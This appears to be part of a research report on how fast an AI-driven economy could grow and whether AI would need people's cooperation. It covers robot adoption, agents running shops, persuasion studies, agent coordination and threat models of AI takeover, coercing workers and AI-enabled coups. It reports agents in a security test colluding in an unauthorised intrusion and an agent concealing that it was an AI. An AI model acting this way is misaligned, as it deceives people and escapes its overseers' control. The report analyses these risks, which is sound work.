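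Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive at first, because investors will outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. More people might work in factories for a while.

Doubling the power supply in about four years means adding an average of a quarter of the original capacity each year. The long waits for gas turbines suggest that investors would have to commit early and with great confidence. Binder acknowledges that they might hesitate, and that construction might be slow until robots had learned to do it well. He also points out that the economy may already have shifted towards automation by the time AI can do every job.

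### Whether robots could do every job

The tables show that industry makes enough machinery and materials to reproduce itself quickly if labour is no obstacle. They contain no evidence that machines can replace the labour, so Binder has to assume it. Vasco Grilo, introducing a podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), similarly thinks the work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence about how likely it is.

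Binder's separate argument for the assumption is that an AI that could do every remote job would have mastered engineering, animation and real-time control, so it should also be able to operate a robot. The machines themselves already seem good enough for a lot of work. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and people with simple two-hook artificial hands farm and weld. This is good evidence that robots lack only a capable controller to do many physical jobs. It is weaker evidence about jobs that depend on touch or on adjusting a machine by feel, and a growing industry would need all of those jobs done too.

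The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti forecast a much slower acceleration because they assume that machines take over tasks gradually. In their model, AI speeds up growth very slowly because output depends on the tasks that people still do. This is consistent with Binder's arithmetic, since the two forecasts differ mainly in whether any essential tasks still require people.

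Binder replies that a few remaining tasks would not limit growth for some time. If people still had to do one task in twenty, everyone who had worked on the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. Twentyfold growth is a little over four doublings, so on the timetable in Part 2 the shortage would begin perhaps ten years after automation. But this works only if most people can learn the remaining task. Displaced drivers could probably inspect finished goods, but few could polish mirrors for chip-making machines.

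Robots in late 2026 are very far from doing every job. ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports that, according to the research firm Counterpoint, manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids between July and September and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists analysts' counts ranging from 19,100 worldwide to over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. All of them imply very rapid growth. Counterpoint's figure for that period, 22,000, was nearly four times the figure for a year earlier.

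Counterpoint Research found in *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) that more than 60 per cent of these robots went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. Manufacturing took 13 per cent and warehouses and logistics 5 per cent, together about 4,000 robots. In December an analyst at the firm said that use in factories and warehouses was still at the proof-of-concept stage, and expected clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

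Some humanoid robots do useful work in factories. Világgazdaság's *400 ezer új kolléga érkezik a Toyotához, egyikük sem kér fizetést* (2026) reports that seven humanoids have worked at Toyota's plant in Woodstock, Canada, since April. The Chinese manufacturer AgiBot has robots sorting good products from faulty ones and says they make no errors, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Setting up the first workstation took four months, but later copies took one to two weeks. If that holds for other jobs, robots could spread fairly quickly through similar factories once the first one works. Toyota has said it may need about 400,000 robots from 2028, but most would be conventional industrial machines, and it has no approved budget for them, according to La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026).

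Robot hands are improving. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026) reports that AgiLink, a company that grew out of AgiBot, has made more than 15,000 dexterous hands, and that its newest model can sense touch over its whole surface. Those hands would be enough for 7,500 robots with two each, but AgiBot alone had made 20,000 robots by September, so many must have simpler grippers or none.

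Reliability is harder to judge, because shipment counts don't show how many robots still work a year later. ITHome's report says that shops, where stock changes often and robots work at all hours, reveal faults that laboratory tests miss. AgiBot told reporters that setting up long-term maintenance is an entirely separate challenge from building a prototype, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

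How much breakdowns matter depends on the robot's price and skill. Binder's $30,000 robot would repay its cost eight times over even if it failed after a year. But a $100,000 robot that does only half of one person's job (1,000 hours a year at $30 an hour) needs more than three years to pay for itself, so buying one that lasts two years loses money.

IDC (2026), another research firm, forecast in April that annual shipments would pass 510,000 in 2030, roughly nine times the likely total for 2026. In Binder's model with emergency staffing, more than 20 million robots are in use about four years after full automation. Reaching that number would require the kind of jump in demand that Denain and Rivière considered, which IDC evidently does not expect by 2030.

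### Chips, trade, land and permits

Binder's robots would be controlled from data centres, so they all need chips. He assumes that matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that rate, an eight-chip server can replace about 130 workers, since it runs all week rather than only during working hours. But the plausible range for the brain's requirement spans a factor of ten thousand. If the true requirement were a hundred times higher than he assumes, a server would replace between one and two workers and cost $425,000, including its share of the data centre. Binder's pessimistic case raises the cost only tenfold. He expects computing costs to keep falling, which makes a shortage of chips more likely to delay the growth than to prevent it.

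The tables also group products that are much harder to make with easier ones from the same industry. A dollar's worth of electronics might be a simple controller or part of an advanced AI chip from TSMC. Part 1 treats the United States as an economy with no trade, so it doesn't address where such goods come from. Part 2 lets existing trade continue, but all growth comes from American plants. The assumption makes sense for the world as a whole, and Binder finds similar growth rates in other rich countries. A single country growing this way would first have to create the industries it lacks, or persuade its suppliers to grow as fast as it did.

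There is physically enough land for the first few doublings. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* (2026), Binder calculates that covering all the world's land with solar panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts. Supplying 100 terawatts, a few doublings of present world power use, would therefore need less than 2 per cent of the land. However, the people who own that land or live near it could object. A robot economy would also need mines, smelters and power lines, which could meet the same opposition as data centres.

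Binder accepts that regulation would slow the growth but doubts that regulation could stop it. If one American state banned the robots, he argues, the factories would move to another, and if the United States banned them, China might still allow them. Stopping the growth would require every country to keep refusing the robots, even as any country that accepted them became vastly richer. This argument is persuasive over several decades, but over ten years it depends on whether the places that accept the robots already have power, suppliers and skilled workers.

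### Doubling in months or weeks

So far Binder has assumed that every industry keeps its present methods. Part 3 drops that assumption but uses only techniques that exist or have existed. A mine without people needs no canteen, payroll department or driver's cabs, and Binder is more confident about these savings than about the others. Factories could also install cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because in an economy that doubles every year, a machine that lasts thirty years does most of its work after the economy has grown so large that the machine's contribution is negligible.

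If robots make labour cheap, older production methods also become attractive again. A steel mill in 1947 needed many workers but less machinery per ton of steel than a modern one. Binder calculates that the American economy's maximum growth rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947, as companies replaced workers with equipment.

With these changes he estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. This estimate is less secure than the figure of about a year, because he also removes all the time spent on permits and assumes the fastest construction yet demonstrated. He leaves out queues for equipment such as turbines and transformers because he doesn't count waiting in a queue as building time. That is reasonable for an economy in which every supplier grows at the same rate, but the economy would start with today's queues, which could slow its first few years.

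Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up further as robots become cheaper to make. Using learning curves from other industries, they estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first three doublings take a year each. The next three would take a year and a half in total, and the three after that nine months. If this continued forever, the number of robots would become infinite after six years. The pattern therefore has to end at some point, and the forecast depends on when it does.

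Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate the fastest possible doubling time. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, and both have brains and muscles. The third stage, nanotechnology, would use machines small enough to match those speeds, so they put the limit at days or weeks. They also extend the learning curves until robots use 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The most aggressive version gives a doubling time of less than a second, which shows that such a long extrapolation deserves little trust.

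Epoch AI considers the biological comparison weak evidence. The fruit fly shows that something physical can double in days, but not that an AI could build a useful industry that grows that fast. Epoch also distrusts GDP forecasts, because an economy a hundred times larger might or might not be able to make nanotechnology. In July 2026 it proposed making estimates for one technology at a time, with explicit assumptions about the AI doing the work.

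To address the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would invent, Epoch AI suggests analysing a billion AIs that are only as good as top human experts. If these AIs could develop a technology within a few years, smarter ones could too. People would at least know which further abilities to argue about when a technology is probably beyond the expert-level AIs.

It identifies only one public example of such an estimate, Binder's design for a solar power system in Part 4. Binder asks how quickly a power system could produce the energy needed to build another one like it, which he calls its energy payback time. This limits how fast an economy that relies on the system can grow. Today's utility-scale solar farms take about a year, partly because manufacturers build them to last for decades. Binder designs panels with very thin layers of material to last one year, and assumes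 plentiful robot labour. The cells he chooses, perovskite tandems, are not yet in large-scale use.

With batteries and 1,000-kilometre power lines, the system generates as much energy as was used to build it in about ten days. When Binder adds the energy needed to build the smelters, factories and vehicles, and the delays in the supply chain, the shortest doubling time becomes 16 days if the factories stand side by side. Across all his designs, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month even if materials spend up to twelve days in transit between steps. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out after a few doublings of world power supply, though seawater contains iodine and other designs might avoid caesium.

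With current methods, the whole economy could not grow as fast as such a system. Binder calculates that even if energy were free, the doubling time of an automated economy would fall only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. He thinks vehicles, robots and silicon chips might limit it even more, since they need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing, and he has no comparable design for a factory that makes them.

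## Whether an AI would need people's cooperation, and could get it

As long as people make the vehicles, robots and chips, an AI system needs their help for almost anything it does in the physical world. The simplest way to get help is to pay for it, which AI systems can already do because hiring someone takes only messages, phone calls and money.

### Working for an AI

The start-up Andon Labs rented a shop in San Francisco on a three-year lease, gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and commissioned a mural. It also advertised jobs online, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna sometimes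 disclosed that it was an AI only if applicants asked.

Luna was worse at managing people than at hiring them. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee asking whether anyone could come in. Two doctors who visited in June could not buy anything because Luna was offline and nobody had authorised the employee on duty to take money. By August 2026 the shop had made sales but no profit.

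In Stockholm, Andon Labs put another agent, Mona, in charge of a café. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes how Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. The baristas supplied judgement as well as labour, as did the wartime foremen, whose decisions were not recorded in the accounts as thinking.

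These were early trials, and such agents can improve. Andon Labs had earlier run a small shop in Anthropic's office with an agent that lost money and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. After the agent got a better model and better tools, the weeks with losses largely disappeared. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that the project went so well after six months that it became a bit boring. But Petersson sells such experiments, and an office shop is a very simple business.

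For an AI with money to spend, finding plenty of willing workers looks easy. RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks, opened in February 2026. Within two weeks it reported 539,000 registered workers in more than 100 countries, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). That figure counts registrations, so it doesn't show how many tasks anyone completed.

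Andon Labs, not Luna, is the legal employer of Luna's staff. The company guarantees their pay and signed the lease, and its managers reviewed the dismissal before carrying it out. Petersson said they would have stepped in if the decision had been illegal or unethical. The workers at Oak Ridge did not know what they were making, but they knew the government backed the job. Luna's employees likewise have a company to complain to. An AI with no such backer could still pay people for small jobs, but renting a factory or employing a workforce for years would be much harder.

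### Changing people's minds

Money is less useful with a regulator, or with residents voting on a data centre, so an AI that needed their permission would have to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured the effect by comparing the final ratings with those of a control group who had chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

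The human persuaders were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. Many then returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

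| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems therefore moved people by about 13 points, and no individual human did reliably better. Their advantage seems to have come from how much they could write. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI systems to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims they made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Claims helped to persuade people whether or not they were accurate, and participants were largely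 unable to tell which ones were false. These conversations were all in writing, and an AI might have no advantage over a good debater at a public meeting, where everyone has to speak at about the same speed.

In another experiment, an AI and 18 professional fundraisers competed to persuade participants to donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the fundraisers' firm had represented for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with a fundraiser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and one with the AI raised it by 21 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on both people's actions and their opinions.

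Most of the persuasive effect wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. In the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months. A power line needs public support through years of hearings, so an AI trying to get one built would have to keep talking to the same residents.

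An AI would also have to get people to listen. The participants in these experiments were paid to take part, whereas most people can close the chat window. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

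The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an open argument. The effect of covert argument may also have been small because people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so it might work better on a subject that comes up every day.

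There is little evidence of how persuasive AI is outside experiments. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use these systems, and argues that if they were as persuasive in practice as in studies, we should be able to see the effects. Tadepalli finds none. This is not conclusive, because a successful covert campaign might leave few traces, but it would be surprising if nobody had tried an open one. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) also thinks that using this ability to gain real influence may be harder than the studies suggest.

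An AI could therefore probably win over some people it can talk to at length, such as an employee or a business partner. Changing the minds of a whole town for several years looks much harder.

### Many copies of one worker

An AI needs fewer human managers if its copies can organise themselves. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes competence, which is how well a worker does a task, from coordination, which is how well workers build on one another's efforts. A larger group can divide its work more finely, but its members have to spend more time explaining things to one another and lose some information in the process.

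In their main example, the number of workers that gives the highest output per person is

m = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1

where c measures coordination and 1.75 is a value chosen for illustration. If c is 0.75, the best size is 6 workers. If c is 0.97, it is about 57, and if c is 0.99, it is 174. Once c reaches 1, output per worker keeps rising however large the group becomes. Competence does not appear in the formula at all. More capable workers raise the output of a group of any size, but they do nothing to make a bigger group work better.

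Unlike people, copies of one AI model can pass on their complete working notes instead of a summary, and they have no careers to protect. So far these advantages have not been enough to make them coordinate well. Imas and colleagues cite 2025 research in which teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks because they misunderstood one another, lost information or failed to check results. In another study, adding agents worsened performance on step-by-step planning by 39 to 70 per cent. Those agents are more than a year old, but the problem remains. Researchers at OpenAI say that agents trained together tend to end up working alone. One of them, Noam Brown, attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents. The 10,000 agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes equations may have worked mostly on their own rather than as an organised group.

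Copies of an AI also share the same weaknesses. Imas and colleagues imagine a programmer who scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer with the opposite scores. By the weak-link formula, each scores only 1.8 overall when working alone, but a team with equal numbers of both scores 5. A team of identical copies gets no such benefit. A team of people with the right mix of skills can therefore outperform an AI that is better on average than any of them, and an AI organisation might want to keep some people for the tasks its copies do badly.

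During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began exchanging messages, and some 700 took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues treat this as a breakdown of organisation, because the agents shared false beliefs about how the test was scored and did not simply carry out their tasks. But the incident also shows that hundreds of agents can act together without being asked.

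Imas and colleagues stress that their model is meant to explore possibilities, not to forecast. Nobody knows when, or whether, AI will coordinate well enough for groups to grow without limit. Until it does, human managers remain valuable. In one scenario, AI surpasses everyone at coding and writing but coordinates no better than before, and people who are good at coordinating earn more than specialists.

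### When AI could do without people

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI systems and machinery that could maintain and expand themselves without human labour. If everyone died of a plague, such systems could run power stations, repair machines, mine quartz and make new chips. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars, disagree about how far away this is. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, with a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

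Part of the disagreement is about robot hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Lee thinks that present robots are far from matching this, and that some abilities may depend on living tissue, which repairs itself. He points out that engineers can build aircraft that outperform birds in many ways, but not a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. Cotra suspects that today's robots are limited mainly by their control, as self-driving cars were, and that better AI would get much more out of existing robot bodies. The remote manipulators and artificial hands that Binder describes support her view, at least for heavy and simple work.

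Lee puts at least as much weight on repair. A prototype may run for two hours on a battery and break down after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Six years before the debate, Lee visited a university where small pavement robots from a company called Starship were delivering lunches. They worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots are still rare. Lee suspects that maintenance costs and low profits held them back. Once someone has built a humanoid with all the abilities of a person, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million or more cheap and reliable ones.

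Lee acknowledges that the quality and quantity of robots can partly substitute for each other. Cheap, sturdy robots with clumsy hands could do most jobs if engineers redesigned other machines to have bigger knobs. He says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even unimpressive ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments have risen quickly in 2026, but most of the robots went to entertainment, research and data collection, so the increase doesn't yet suggest he was wrong.

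They also disagree about tacit knowledge. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine working and have never written them down. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on this knowledge, since chip production can't keep up with demand. She also expects future systems to be able to learn a job by reading the manuals, doing it badly at first and improving by trial and error.

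The history of nuclear weapons fits Cotra's reply fairly well. New weapons laboratories without the unwritten skills had more failures and took longer, but eventually succeeded. But while they learned, they could count on electricity, spare parts and experienced suppliers. In Lee's example, the people who know how to make the spare parts would be missing too.

### Thousands of people or tens of millions

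Full self-sufficiency may matter less than how many people an AI still needs. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Cotra can imagine a later stage with millions of robots and only a few thousand people, who wear cameras and earpieces and do what the robots can't. Such AI-directed human labour would not require the workers to be experts.

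Lee thinks something like it could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace people altogether, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. But he doubts that a few thousand workers would be enough and thinks it might take tens of millions. Modern industry has a huge number of small jobs in awkward places, such as crawl spaces and telephone poles. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 per cent of the work, that person has to be in Chile.

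The last few tasks left to people can require far more workers than their share of the work suggests. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 million people keep the AI industry and its suppliers going, and that robots take over 99 per cent of their work. If the remaining tasks were all in one place, 200,000 people could do them. But if the tasks were spread over 500,000 mines, substations, factories and repair depots, each needing somebody on hand at all times, they would require 2 million people, because covering every hour of the week takes four people working 42 hours each. Most of the 2 million would have little to do. Travelling repair crews or fewer, larger sites would reduce the number.

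Lee adds that if an AI economy could manage with a thousand people, it could probably manage with none, because it could use robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them. The number of people it needs might therefore stay in the millions for a long time and then fall quickly. Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track this number from year to year. She thinks the danger of an AI seizing power depends heavily on it, since coercing or winning over a few hundred people is much easier than securing the work of a million.

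Cotra's shorter forecast also includes a route without humanoid robots, in which very capable AI might direct people and other robots in laboratory research and develop tiny machines that copy themselves, perhaps partly biological ones. Lee accepts that sufficiently clever AI would probably find something eventually, but thinks it might take decades.

### Whether needing people would hold an AI back

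The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned that losing a conflict with a very powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. An essay by the research group AI Impacts argues that the AI would then probably doom itself too. Its data centres need electricity from power stations that people run. Its chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. If Lee is right that restarting chip production without its workers could take decades, the chips would wear out long before new ones arrived.

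The essay considers whether the AI could learn to do all this work itself. The AI could be confident of that only after practising, and AI Impacts thinks people would notice an AI making its own chips or running its own grid much more easily than they would notice deceptive answers. The AI might instead persuade or force the necessary workers to keep working, but there are many of them and they live all over the world.

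One reader objects that the essay does not seriously consider how an AI might solve these problems, and so overlooks obvious ways of easing them. The reader thinks the useful question is how long an AI would need people, which is certainly longer than zero days, and that seems right. The essay shows that an AI with long-term goals would have a good reason to wait, but this reason weakens with every job that machines take over. AI Impacts admits that this reason also gives no protection against an AI that misjudges its own abilities or does not care whether it survives.

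In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone without having bodies or being cleverer than people. Using Cotra's earlier research, he calculates that the computers used to train an AI could afterwards run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, because training takes so much computing power. If each copy could do the work of a skilled person with a computer, the copies would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and they could earn money to pay for more copies.

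Karnofsky asks readers to picture the same number of highly skilled people on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Most readers would presumably worry, because those people could do business, recruit allies and operate machines remotely even though they could not touch anything on Earth. He leaves aside why AI systems might want to do this and assumes that they would work together, which is a large assumption for now, given the evidence on coordination. His argument depends less on human allies, because he thinks recruiting them is only one of several ways the AIs could secure property and computers of their own.

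An AI that depends on people has a reason to keep them alive and working, but that dependence gives it no reason to leave them in charge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose any real influence over the future but may still be alive and prosperous. Disempowerment could happen gradually, as institutions hand more and more decisions to AI. It would not require self-sufficient AI, because people could keep doing the physical work.

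Extinction would be much harder to cause. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places and in very different circumstances, so even a worldwide disaster would probably leave survivors who could adapt. Anyone who claims that AI could cause extinction has to explain why rescue, adaptation and recovery would all fail. In a 2025 study from the research organisation RAND, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Michael Vermeer and colleagues similarly judged that causing extinction would be immensely difficult, even with nuclear weapons, but they could not rule it out. Among the things an AI would need, they listed the ability to influence people and to keep operating once nobody was left to maintain it.

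Destroying something can still take far less infrastructure than building it. A complicated system works only if nearly all of its parts work, so a single fault can stop it. The Soviet Union spent years preparing the N1 rocket and its launch pad, and one failed flight wrecked the pad in moments. Trust can be just as fragile, and in parts of Pakistan a news story about one fake vaccination drive undid years of work to build it. The historical programmes in this report are therefore a better guide to how long an AI would need to build an economy than to how long it would need to damage one.

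The damage is seldom permanent, though, because people repair things. Engineers rebuild launch pads, and vaccinators return to villages. To do permanent harm, an attacker would have to overcome these efforts everywhere at once. As long as an AI depends on the same power stations and factories as everyone else, losing them would harm it too.

### Orders that people can refuse

The need for cooperation has also limited what people can do. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to collect taxes, guard prisons and fire on crowds, and those soldiers and officials can refuse. In August 1991 a group of Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow. Members of an elite security unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal does not always work. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos on principle, but the bomb project had thousands of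 other scientists and carried on.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check. If AI systems can do the work of officials and soldiers, a small group that controls those systems may no longer need many people's cooperation. Davidson and his coauthors worry in particular about AI systems built to obey one leader, hidden loyalties trained into a system, and a few people having sole access to the most capable models. The danger is greatest where the same person can both order the work and decide what the AI will refuse to do.

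An AI could in principle be a better check on illegal orders than a person. Developers could train it to refuse them, and it would have no family to threaten and no career to lose. But copies of one model would all tend to make the same choice, so if their training is wrong, they might all obey. Among a thousand human officials, some will refuse an order that others accept, and they can warn the public.

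Persuasion raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Hackenburg and colleagues note that companies, campaigns and governments could use AI to replace the professional persuaders they now employ in written campaigns. Those professionals can turn down a client or resign over a lie. The firms that supply the AI could also tilt public debates by deciding which positions their models can be used to argue for. But AI might also give a small charity better fundraising than the team of fundraisers it could never afford.

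How soon the check weakens depends on the kind of work. Analysts, clerks and press officers work mostly on computers, so AI could replace many of them before robots become capable. Police officers and soldiers have to be physically present, and a government would need large numbers of reliable machines to replace them. It would also need technicians to repair those machines and electricians to keep the data centres running, and these workers could refuse to cooperate too.
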